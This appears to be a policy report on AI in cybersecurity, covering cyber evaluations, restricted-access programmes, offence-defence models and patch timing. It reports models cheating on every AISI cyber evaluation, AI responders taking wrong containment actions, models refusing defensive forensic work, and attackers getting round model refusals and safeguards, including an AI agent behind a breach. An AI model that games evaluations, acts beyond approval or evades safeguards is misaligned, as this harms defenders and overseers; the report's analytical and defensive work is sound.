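The engineer's approval is still worth having, because AI responders often act against the wrong target. *OpenSec* (2026) tested leading models on 40 simulated incidents each. GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong containment action in 82.5% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 45%. Both identified the real threat whenever they acted, so the errors came from a lack of restraint. Sonnet 4.5 was more cautious, but it took no containment action in more than a third of incidents.

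A power company could avoid part of the delay by approving some actions in advance. The AI could disconnect an office laptop on its own at night, since a mistake would lose someone only an hour's work. Switching a substation by mistake could black out a town, so a half-hour delay may be justified.

Defenders sometimes also restrict what their AI reads, because an attacker can plant misleading text in the evidence. *StateFence* (2026) measured the effect of this in a controlled test with four models. A broad filter that removed attack content cut the average success rate to 46.1%, because it also removed evidence the models needed. With a narrower filter that kept the technical traces of the attack, the rate was 95.3%. Much of the loss in performance from a restriction like this evidently depends on how carefully defenders design it.

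#### Weaker models for unverified users

Some developers answer a sensitive request with a less capable model instead of refusing it. TechRadar reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 passes cybersecurity questions to an older, less capable model. Developers run programmes that give vetted defenders fuller access, but a company that applies during an attack may get access too late. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the breach.

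How much a defender loses by using a weaker model depends on the difficulty of the work. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), a study of AI in incident analysis, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 80.51% of medium-hard malware tasks, while DeepSeek-Reasoner and o3-mini succeeded on less than half. Simple jobs, such as reading an unencrypted ransomware script, needed little analysis.

Preparation can make up for some of the difference. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) tested systems that select the relevant evidence and give it to a model. On recordings of malicious network traffic, a Llama model running on local machines found 81% of what the experts had found, and a small security model from Cisco found 71%. Most of the GPT models found between 64% and 69%. A hospital that had built such a system before an attack could lose much less if it had to fall back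 on a modest model.

#### Loss of service

In June 2026, the United States put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a report that users could get round their safeguards, and Anthropic suspended all access to both models. Customers regained partial access weeks later, with stricter safeguards, according to Telkom University's *AI Safety Regulations in the U.S. Could Give Hackers an Edge* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article. A defender that had done nothing wrong could lose its best model without warning and get back one that refused more requests.

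Refusals barely affect monitoring, but losing access to a model can disrupt it. Hugging Face noticed its intruder partly because a language model sorted its alerts. If a hospital relied on one hosted model for this, its staff would have to sort alerts by hand as soon as the provider withdrew the model or suspended the hospital's account for sending malicious code. A second supplier or a local model would protect the hospital in both cases.

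A government ban could also take away the local model. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) accepts that Chinese models may contain hidden flaws, but points out that a ban would have left Hugging Face with only the models that had refused to help.

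### Whether the rules bind only the defender

Levinson, who runs the student competition, calls the imbalance between restricted defenders and unrestricted attackers "the paramount problem of our time". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails" and that defenders need the same capabilities. He has a commercial interest in this argument because Hugging Face depends on open models, but his team did experience the problem he describes. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, sees no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models will do. He cited a developer who said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical bugs after American models refused, but SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that this rests on the developer's word.

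Developers often struggle to distinguish defensive work from hacking. The journalists Soni and Singh report that AI companies are wary of relaxing their models' safeguards because attackers have got round them in recent breaches. The Hugging Face case supports that caution. The models that broke in were running with reduced safeguards, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that this made them far more capable hackers. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. OpenAI is judging its own safeguards, but the claim is plausible because similar safeguards at another company blocked even the investigation.

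The rules also bind attackers. The Aur0ra affiliates got round commercial models' refusals, but it took effort, and a provider can close an attacker's account, as Cursor did with HexagonalRodent's. Without refusals and monitoring, anyone with a credit card, including the many criminals who could not run a model themselves, could use the strongest models for attacks.

Ransomware groups, however, can get GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did. Within about a week of its release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how to use it, and Axios points out that no provider can detect or ban them. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, a security company, told Axios that much of the AI-written malware seen so far was not very good and that few criminals had the skill to use AI on a large scale. That reassurance will not last, because the models are improving quickly. In August, Axios' *A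 Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained a successor, GLM-5.3, and would delay releasing its weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. The delay will help hardly anyone except defenders who already have fixes ready to install.

The dispute therefore depends on what attackers can already download. Developers are justified in refusing a task that no open-weight model can do, because the refusal keeps the ability from most middle-tier adversaries. Once an open-weight model can do the task, refusing it withholds little from an organised attacker and hinders the defender as much as before. By July 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 could decode an intruder's logs, so refusing that task withheld little. Caution was easier to justify for finding new flaws in phone apps, because GLM-5.2 found fewer than half as many as GPT-5.6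 Sol.

Better rules could reduce the burden on defenders without removing the protection. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by its technical content, weighing how much the answer would help an attack against how much it would help a defence and how often honest users ask for it. A request to decode commands that an intruder has already run would probably do well on such a test. Campbell and colleagues want models to consider the user's intent and authority. This is closer to how a security team works, but intent and authority are easier to fake unless the provider has checked who is asking. Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

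### Restriction by design: Scientist AI

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed limiting whether an AI can act at all, whereas refusals limit only which requests it will answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but pursue no goals of its own. One part would propose theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities instead of a flat yes or no. The system is a research proposal, so defenders such as hospitals cannot buy it.

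Hugging Face mostly needed explanations from GLM-5.2, so a working Scientist AI might have suited the job. Given the logs, it could have estimated the probability that the intruder had used a particular password, or that a strange file was malicious rather than leftover test code. Keeping several explanations open would help most where evidence is unreliable, and Lee warns that AI attackers leave behind partly invented material.

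A defender using a Scientist AI would still need someone to collect the evidence and decide what to ask. Hugging Face used agents to work through its logs, but a Scientist AI would only answer questions. It could tell a phone maker that a flaw was probably exploitable, but it would not build an attack to prove it. At the power company, it could say that an intruder probably controlled a machine, but an engineer would have to disconnect it. The design is therefore a small handicap in forensics but a large one in containment, where minutes matter most.

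Bengio and colleagues suggest recovering some of the speed by using the Scientist AI as a check on an ordinary agent. The agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that it will cause harm, and the system blocks the action if the probability is too high. This might prevent many of the mistakes that *OpenSec* found without waking an engineer for each one. But the defender would then be running an agent again, and its safety would depend on how accurate those estimates were during an attack unlike any in the training data. People would also have to set the threshold, and a hospital that set it low would often have the system stop and call someone, while setting it high might let the agent disconnect a ward.

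A Scientist AI never acts, but its honest explanation of how a flaw works is useful to a spyware vendor as well as to the phone maker. A developer offering one would therefore still have to decide who may ask it about flaws.

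## Comparing attack and defence in tests, and the value of early access

The best-known public test of how well AI models attack a network is a simulated company called The Last Ones. The UK's AISI built it with about 20 computers across four subnetworks and a 32-step attack that ends with control of the whole network. The model starts with access to the network, like a ransomware affiliate who has bought a stolen login. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

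Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model behind Project Glasswing, was the first to do so. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 had finished in 2 of 10 in an earlier AISI test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, but a difference of one success in ten attempts means very little.

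By July, more models had finished the attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), lists four closed models and one open-weight model, Kimi K3.

| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Finished the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | 11 | Never |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Never |
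| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| The best US models by July | 28.5 | Up to 7 of 10 |

The testers switched off the closed US models' external safeguards, so these figures show more capability than an ordinary customer would get. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attacking. A ransomware group that downloaded it in the summer of 2026 had a model that could sometimes complete a 20-hour attack on its own.

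A run is also cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full-length run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2.

The Last Ones is easier to attack than most real targets because it has no security staff or defensive software, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. Its designers also made sure that a route to the end exists. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. That limit is less reassuring for a school whose network nobody watches at night, because its defences are much like the simulation's.

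AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, models an industrial control system, so it matters more to a power company. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the simulated network. A month later, the newer version completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

### How fast attack skills are growing

AISI also measures progress by the length of task, in hours of human expert work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A separate study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals for comparison, found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

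The choice of estimate matters to a power company planning a year ahead. After a year, the tasks would be nearly three times as long if their length doubled every eight months, and almost six times as long if it doubled every 4.7 months.

AISI warns against treating the trend as a forecast. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and it has timed few people on those. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure how good the best models are. To keep results comparable, AISI also limits the computing each model may use, so the results understate what a well-funded attacker could get. Leaving out any single model, however, moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

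Models can also get high scores by cheating, which they would have less opportunity to do on a real network. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

### Attacks on real software

Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, sets the models tasks on real products with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's Astra model solved 86 of 226 such tasks, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the process, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device. The testers had turned off the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer, so a spyware vendor would have needed another exploit to use the browser flaw in a real attack.

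Astra was about as good at avoiding detection as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeding on 52% of those tasks compared with 51%. If this holds outside the laboratory, Astra has weakened a hospital's monitoring less than it has weakened the security of the hospital's unpatched software.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more alarming. It says the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems" if it has the right tools and access. Irregular, which tested Astra with OpenAI, saw no successful attack on "fully hardened targets", and Astra solved none of the tasks in the hardest group. Both can be true, because a system can be well protected without being fully hardened, though most hospitals don't meet even the lower standard.

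### Setting AI attackers against AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI defender worked in a network while an AI attacker was trying to break in. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a small model that an organisation can run on its own machines. When the two models were tested as attackers in a set of simulated networks, Opus 4.6 captured 67 of the 164 flags (markers that prove a break-in) and alias2-mini captured none. The tests with alias2-mini as defender therefore show what can happen when the defender's model is much weaker than the attacker's.

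The defender also had the advantage of knowing the network's layout and holding the administrator passwords, while the attacker had to discover everything for itself.

The researchers began with two simple networks and gave the attacker an hour on each.

| Defence | Flags lost, 6 machines | Flags lost, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One AI on a single machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
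| An AI on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One AI controlling every machine | 0 | 0 |

Both defending models did equally well, and a single AI in control of all the machines cost between $1 and $7 per session. Protecting only one machine was almost worthless on the larger network, because the attacker used one of the many others with the same flaw. (The study credits some of these defences with 33% success, but the attacker also missed a third of the flags when there was no defender at all.)

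The defenders got perfect scores on the larger network by blocking connections so broadly that every server became unreachable. In a hospital, this would keep an intruder away from patient records but also stop doctors from opening them.

In 2025, Francesco Balassone, who also worked on *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, and other colleagues ran AI attackers and defenders against each other in 23 hacking contests. The defenders patched successfully in 54% of cases, while the attackers got in 28% of the time. But the defenders' rate fell to 24% when a patch counted only if the service kept running, and to 15% when they also had to keep out every intrusion. Neither of these lower rates differed significantly from the attackers' rate.

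#### Two larger networks

The second part of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* used two exercises from a company that runs cyber drills for military and government clients. One simulates a technology company, and the other simulates a healthcare provider and a government agency with connected networks. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker.

| Defender | Technology company | Healthcare provider and agency |
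|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 13 machines lost in about 4 hours | Every machine lost in about 48 hours, over several sessions |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 lost in about 12 hours | None lost |
| alias2-mini | 11 of 13 lost in under 5 hours | None lost |

At the technology company, Opus 4.6 used its head start to change the staff passwords but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system unchanged. The attacker logged in there and found one of the new staff passwords in the system's records. Alias2-mini detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6, but it did not change any staff passwords. Four hours in, it accidentally locked itself out of its own machine.

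The stronger model still failed to stop the attack, but it made the attack take three times as long. The extra eight hours could be decisive for a hospital if they extend an attack from the middle of the night into the working day, when staff are there to disconnect the affected machines.

At the healthcare provider and agency, the two models got the same result for different reasons. Opus 4.6 detected the attack after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. Alias2-mini put some of its firewall rules on the wrong machine and watched the wrong part of the network. The attacker failed anyway, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limited how often anyone could try to log in.

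*Synthetic APTs* (2026), a later study that also used Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini, found the same split. The attacker compromised the company network in every run, while every run on the other network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. In these experiments, the state of the network before the attack predicted the result better than the choice of defending model. The attacker needed no software flaw to compromise the undefended technology company, only default and reused passwords, and a hospital can change such passwords without AI.

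This evidence comes from a small group of researchers. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* comes from a team that mostly works at Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini and so benefits from results that make small models look capable. The team ran each match on the larger networks only once. The comparison may also be unfair to alias2-mini, because the team wrote the defender's instructions for Opus 4.6 and did not adapt them for alias2-mini.

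More independent evidence is starting to appear. *LEGION* (2026) tests AI agents as investigators in a simulated company, where they must find a few signs of an attack among much misleading material. The agents failed, and in different ways from people. If that difference holds up, a hospital analyst working with an AI might catch attacks that either would miss alone. This early result covers only a few simulated companies and models, and the comparison with people is still under way.

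### What none of the tests measures

A ransomware group or a smaller state has staff who choose the target, restart agents that get stuck and use what they learn in the next attempt, rather than sending one agent into a network and waiting. At $85 a run, an OC3 budget of $1 million would pay for more than 11,000 runs of The Last Ones. The longest attack in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* lasted about 48 hours over several sessions, whereas Conti's attackers were inside the Irish health service's network for eight weeks.

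The AI attackers in these tests also cannot buy anything. A cartel could bribe an administrator for a password that the AI attacker had to guess, and a state could spend $500,000 on an exploit for software that the test treats as secure. Either purchase could defeat the defence of the healthcare provider, which succeeded mainly because of strong passwords.

The tests leave out just as much on the defender's side. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues let their AI defenders change passwords and block traffic immediately without approval, which a power company would probably never allow. They compared a strong model with a weak one, but did not test a strong model that refuses to examine malicious code, as the commercial models refused to do at Hugging Face. Their results with Opus 4.6 are therefore probably too optimistic for a capability-restricted defender.

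In other ways, the tests are too pessimistic. They end when the attacker controls the machines, so they count some attacks as defeats even though a hospital with clean backups would recover from them in days. Under this report's definition, that hospital's defence would have succeeded.

AISI announced in April and again in May that it would add active defences to its simulations. As of late November 2026, its list of publications includes no results from a simulation with active defences.

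### What early access has produced

Early access to a strong model lets a defender look for flaws before attackers have a model that can find them. The value of this head start depends on how many fixes reach people's machines before it ends, but the published figures are mostly about finding flaws.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes Glasswing as an initiative of more than $100 million. Glasswing's best-known result is that it had found over 10,000 serious flaws by June 2026. Presumably far fewer had been fixed, because patching was part of the bottleneck.

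OpenAI's figures mostly describe who has access. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, checks defenders' identities before giving them less restricted models. *Scaling Verified AI Access for Cyber Defenders*, a third-party summary of an OpenAI announcement, puts the programme's size at thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its Daybreak programme in August and offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber. The two Chrome flaws that this model found are among the few public examples that went from discovery to a released fix.

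AISI staff spent two weeks using several frontier models to search a test copy of their own research platform for flaws. AISI says they found and fixed several real problems, including a wrong setting that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. They could fix what they found because they also ran the system. A phone maker has the same advantage with its operating system, but a hospital that finds a flaw in a scanner has to wait for the scanner's maker to fix it.

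The best independent figures that separate finding flaws from fixing them come from a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the August 2025 final, AI systems searched real software into which the organisers had inserted 70 flaws. They found 54 and fixed 43. They also found 18 unplanted flaws and supplied fixes for 11 of them.

Measured times for each stage come from different years and different kinds of software, so they give only a rough picture.

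| Stage | What was measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | AISI's search of its own platform | Two weeks |
| Writing a fix | AI systems in the DARPA contest | 45 minutes on average |
| Releasing a fix | Software makers, after a report from Google's Project Zero in 2021 | 52 days on average |
| Installing fixes | Organisations in Verizon's 2024 breach report, for half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to use | 55 days |

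AI has made the first two stages fast, but the other two still take almost all the time. A software maker has to check that a fix breaks nothing else, and a hospital has to find an hour when it can switch the machine off. Verizon found that large-scale attacks on such flaws typically appeared within five days.

The two weeks, 52 days and 55 days add up to about four months, at which point the average organisation would still be missing half of its fixes. AISI's range for the open-weight lag is four to seven months, so the organisation would have between zero and about three months to install the rest before the lead runs out. A phone maker can do much better, because it releases its own fixes and most phones install them automatically.

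Defenders' lead may also be shorter than a programme's launch date suggests. Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI point out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and AISI dates both models to April 2026. Glasswing's partners still had an advantage because their attackers would have had to get round GPT-5.5's safeguards, but that advantage came more from having permission to use a model's cyber capabilities than from having a more capable model. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* predicts that such advantages will shrink further as open-weight models improve and competition pushes developers to relax their rules.

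Developers are meanwhile withholding their models' newest abilities for longer. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said a group of testers would get its most advanced security functions first, followed by wider access for approved defenders. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the products companies can buy off the shelf are now, by design, a step behind what the developers know their models can do.

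### Who is left out

The United States alone has about 6,000 hospitals and 13,000 school districts. Nearly all of them were still outside the programmes even after Glasswing expanded in June and OpenAI approved hundreds of teams. Institutions in poorer countries have even less chance of a place, because developers started with large companies and the makers of widely used software.

Organisations without early access often cannot pay for an alternative. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, note that small businesses and charities often cannot afford human experts to test their networks, and ask whether AI could do it for less. At $85 a run it probably could, but a model that refuses to attack the customer's own network is of limited use for this testing.

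Supporters of the programmes reply that a hospital does not need the model, because it uses the same browsers, phones and operating systems as everyone else and will receive the fixes. Much of this is true. A clinic in Malawi gets the same Chrome update as a bank in New York, usually without doing anything. OpenAI's free scanning had also reached more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code ends up in products that hospitals and schools buy. Choosing partners by how many people depend on their software is a sensible way to ration a dangerous model.

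A fix protects only those who install it. Microsoft released a fix for the Windows flaw behind WannaCry on 14 March 2017, but the attack still disrupted about a third of NHS hospital trusts in England 59 days later. The infected trusts were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Publishing a fix can even increase the risk for a time, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. Each fix for the thousands of flaws found through Glasswing could give attackers that opportunity against hospitals that are slow to update.

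Shared fixes also cannot repair mistakes specific to one organisation. No software update would have removed the reused passwords that let the AI attacker take over the simulated technology company, or corrected the wrong setting that AISI found in its own platform. Someone has to look for such mistakes on each network. A government can do part of this for its public bodies, and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a British trial of frontier models for this work. Countries that don't have or can't afford such a centre will have to rely on whatever models their hospitals can download or buy.

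A place in Glasswing is therefore worth most to the phone maker, which can fix a newly discovered flaw on millions of phones within weeks. A regional hospital would probably gain more from two extra technicians to install updates and change default passwords, since it already has more known problems than it can fix.

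## Finding the point at which the defence breaks

Two extra technicians help a hospital only if they install fixes before attackers find and use the same flaws. The break point is where attackers start using flaws before the defender fixes them. Researchers have argued for years about whether AI favours attackers or defenders, and their arguments show what a numerical test has to include.

### Whether defenders can copy a rival's strategy

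The most hopeful argument comes from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which considers AI systems that pursue goals people do not share. Christiano assumed that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain long-term influence, a group of people with similar resources and AI that serves them has an equally good one.

The name comes from a game theory proof about games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible. The proof only establishes that a good strategy exists, so the first player does not have to imitate the opponent's moves.

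If a rival controls 1% of all resources and people with helpful AI control the other 99%, those people could split into 99 groups, each as rich as the rival. Each group could then do as well as the rival, and together they should keep about 99%. By the same reasoning, a phone maker that is much richer than a spyware vendor should be able to use AI to find more flaws than the vendor.

Christiano discusses many ways the assumption could fail, and some apply to restricted AI. If making an AI safe also makes it less capable, a rival can think of strategies that the safe AI cannot. A rival can also threaten the lives of people who have no equivalent threat to make in return. A ransomware group does this when it shuts down a hospital's systems, because the group has no patients of its own whom the hospital could threaten.

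Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, raised an objection in the comments on Christiano's post that applies to requiring human approval. An AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, which a rival can exploit. People may also fail to understand a subtle strategy well enough to adopt it. Christiano replied that he had broad wishes in mind, such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", and that the AI would work out the details. Wei Dai answered that Christiano relied on narrow wishes when arguing that the AI was safe and on broad ones when arguing that it could compete.

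The power company's AI is closer to the narrow kind, because an engineer has to approve each change. Wei Dai's objection is therefore stronger against this defender than against the AI Christiano imagined.

Holding a majority of resources also protects defenders only as a group. Hospitals could together be far richer than every ransomware group and still lose one hospital to an attack, because they do not pool staff or money when one of them is attacked. And a defender cannot copy a surprise attack that has already disabled it. The assumption is therefore more reassuring for the phone maker, which holds its resources in one organisation and can recover from a setback.

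### Whether attackers can do what defenders will not

Steven Byrnes, also an AI safety researcher, argued more pessimistically in 2022 that destroying things may be easier than protecting them, and that cautious people will not let their AI take the drastic steps that protection might require. He was writing about AI that escapes human control, but a power company faces a smaller version of the problem. It has to protect every substation, and it is not allowed to break into an attacker's computers to stop the attack.

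*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that the people who run a defensive AI have to obey the law, while an attacker can steal money, hijack servers and deceive people. A private security company can defend its client's systems but can legally do little outside them. An AI working for the police could go further, but only within the state's territory and after someone had broken the law. The essay adds that if an attacker can win outright in one area, such as biological weapons, success in every other area will not save the defender.

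The law also gives defenders advantages. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* lists money, staff, public trust and cooperation with the authorities. Police used such powers to seize LockBit's servers, which no hospital could have done. Middle-tier adversaries also seldom want to destroy everything, because a ransomware group needs a victim that can pay and a spyware vendor needs phones that still work. (Iran's attack on Saudi Aramco is an exception.)

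Breaking into one part of a network is often not enough for an attack to succeed. An intruder who takes over a hospital's reception computer still has to reach the patient records and the backups. The hospital can put obstacles in the way, and it can restore destroyed data from an offline copy. A region cannot restore a destroyed transformer from a copy, so Byrnes's first point is stronger for physical damage than for data.

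In the 23 hacking contests in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), attackers did not do significantly better than defenders once defenders had to keep their services running. This is some evidence against a built-in advantage for attackers, but it does not show that the two sides were equal, because a real difference could easily go undetected in 23 contests. The paper also notes that a contest does not directly reproduce the slow patching found in places such as hospitals.

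### Whether more AI on both sides favours attack or defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their model, a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker can expect to have this many zero-days:

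A × (N − D) ÷ N

Suppose the system has 100 flaws. In the middle column below, both sides make the same effort. In the last column, restrictions halve the defender's effort.

| Flaws the attacker finds | Zero-days, equal defender | Zero-days, defender at half effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

When both sides search harder for flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because two people searching a large system at random rarely find the same ones. The defender benefits later, once it has found most of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. The half-effort column extends their model to a capability-restricted defender. The defender's worst point is twice as bad as with equal effort and comes later, and the defender finds every flaw only after the attacker has made twice the effort needed to find them all.

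Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that nobody introduces new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. New flaws would delay the defensive stage, perhaps indefinitely. Related discoveries would help the defender, because the attacker would keep finding flaws that the defender already knew about. Such overlap seems plausible when both sides use similar models.

The model also counts a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, but in practice somebody has to fix it first. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) reports an analysis by the security company Tuskira of 1,596 verified flaws that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found in open-source software over about nine weeks. Only about 6% had a fix when Tuskira checked, though some maintainers may have fixed flaws without saying so. If a defender found 90 of 100 flaws but had fixed 6% of those,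 an attacker who also found 90 would have about 85 usable zero-days instead of nine.

That is an interim result from a programme still under way, and better-staffed projects do much better. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that Mozilla used AI to find and fix 271 bugs for a single release of the Firefox browser. A maker that controls its own code could reach the defensive stage for part of its product while a hospital's older equipment remains in the offensive stage.

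#### When equal speed is not enough

Attackers may gain even if AI speeds up both sides equally. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models each flaw as attracting attackers until the defender patches it. Attackers can bring in others, and each one leaves after using the flaw. In this model, the average number of successful exploits stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the rate at which the defender can discover flaws and its spare capacity to patch them.

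Suppose each attacker recruits 1.5 others a month and attackers leave at a rate of one a month, so their number grows at a rate of 0.5. The defender discovers flaws at a rate of one a month and stays ahead. If AI triples both recruitment and discovery but attackers leave no faster, the number of attackers grows at a rate of 3.5 while discovery reaches only three, so the defender falls behind even though both sides improved by the same factor.

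The average is infinite because a few flaws stay open for a very long time and attract an enormous number of attacks. Cosandal and colleagues also studied a version in which attackers lose interest in a flaw, which is more realistic for most old flaws. Their result is therefore a warning about neglected flaws rather than a forecast for a typical one.

### A timing test

None of these arguments says how many days a defender has. The following test is this report's own illustration. For flaws that AI can find, the defence holds if:

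access lag > time to find + time to fix and install + delay from restrictions

If finding a flaw takes 30 days, fixing it and installing the fix takes 60, and restrictions add 30, the defender can patch in time only if attackers get a comparable model more than 120 days later. Open-weight models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks, or about 122 to 213 days, so a defender facing attackers who use them would finish with at least two days to spare. If a thief takes the weights on the day the defender first uses the model, the lag is zero and the defender can't patch in time. A defender whose equipment takes two years to patch would be too late in both cases.

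The lag can also be negative. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that keeping a model private delays only those who can't get something similar elsewhere. A rich criminal group may find a substitute sooner than a hospital does, and the restriction then gives the group a head start. Releasing the weights would not necessarily be better, since it would also help many minor criminals who could not have found a substitute.

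#### Why passing on average may not be enough

The 120 days and the lag are both averages. Commey assumes that the defender's deployment and the adversary's search for a substitute each have their own constant daily chance of finishing. If the model is never publicly released, the defender's chance of finishing first is then the average lag divided by the sum of the average lag and the average delay.

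With a delay of 120 days, this gives the defender a 50% chance if the lag is four months and a 64% chance if it is seven. A 90% chance would require a lag nine times as long as the delay, or about three years. These odds are probably too low for open-weight models, which have followed the best closed ones fairly regularly, but more realistic for theft, which could happen at any time.

Patching times are also very uneven. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) found in real data that a few flaws take far longer than average to fix. An assessor should therefore run the test on the important system that is slowest to be patched, as well as on a typical one.

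#### A second clock after the fix

The test assumes that the adversary has to find the flaw on its own. Once a maker publishes a fix, an attacker can work out the flaw from it. An older model may be good enough for that, so access lag then offers little protection.

In SC Media's *Most organizations that miss 24-hour patch window report breaches*, Daniel Shechter, who runs the security company Miggo, said that one of his researchers had rebuilt and weaponised a flaw this way in 60 minutes, using a non-frontier model and $10 worth of tokens. Shechter has a commercial interest in the claim because he sells protection against such attacks, but attackers have moved almost as fast. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printing. The agents first broke into a real system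 in under four hours, and the attacker compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

Even if a defender passes the main test, attackers can compromise its machines between the release of a fix and its installation. A hospital that takes weeks to install updates cannot rely on patching alone. Until the update is in place, it can disconnect the vulnerable program from the internet or block the attack at the edge of its network.

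The simple test is also unfair to the defender because it assumes the attacker needs no time to work. An adversary who gets a model today still has to find a flaw, build an exploit and reach the victim. For a ransomware affiliate without experts, that could add weeks to the lag.

### What repeated attempts do to the odds

Passing the test on most flaws still leaves some open, and an adversary can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

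1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a hundred attempts will succeed at least once 87% of the time. If the chance is 0.2%, that falls to 18%. RAND's experts scored the chance of success for a single operation, and their lowest score covers anything up to 20%. If the true chance were 20%, ten independent operations would succeed at least once 89% of the time, so even an attack with the lowest score can be a serious threat if the adversary keeps trying.

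However, attempts against the same hospital are probably not independent, because they have a lot in common. Suppose the 2% is an average across hospitals, where 2% have a weakness the agent can always use and the other 98% have none. A hundred attempts against one randomly chosen hospital would then have only a 2% chance of succeeding at least once, because repeating a failed attack would not help. A hundred attempts spread across a hundred different hospitals would still have an 87% chance.

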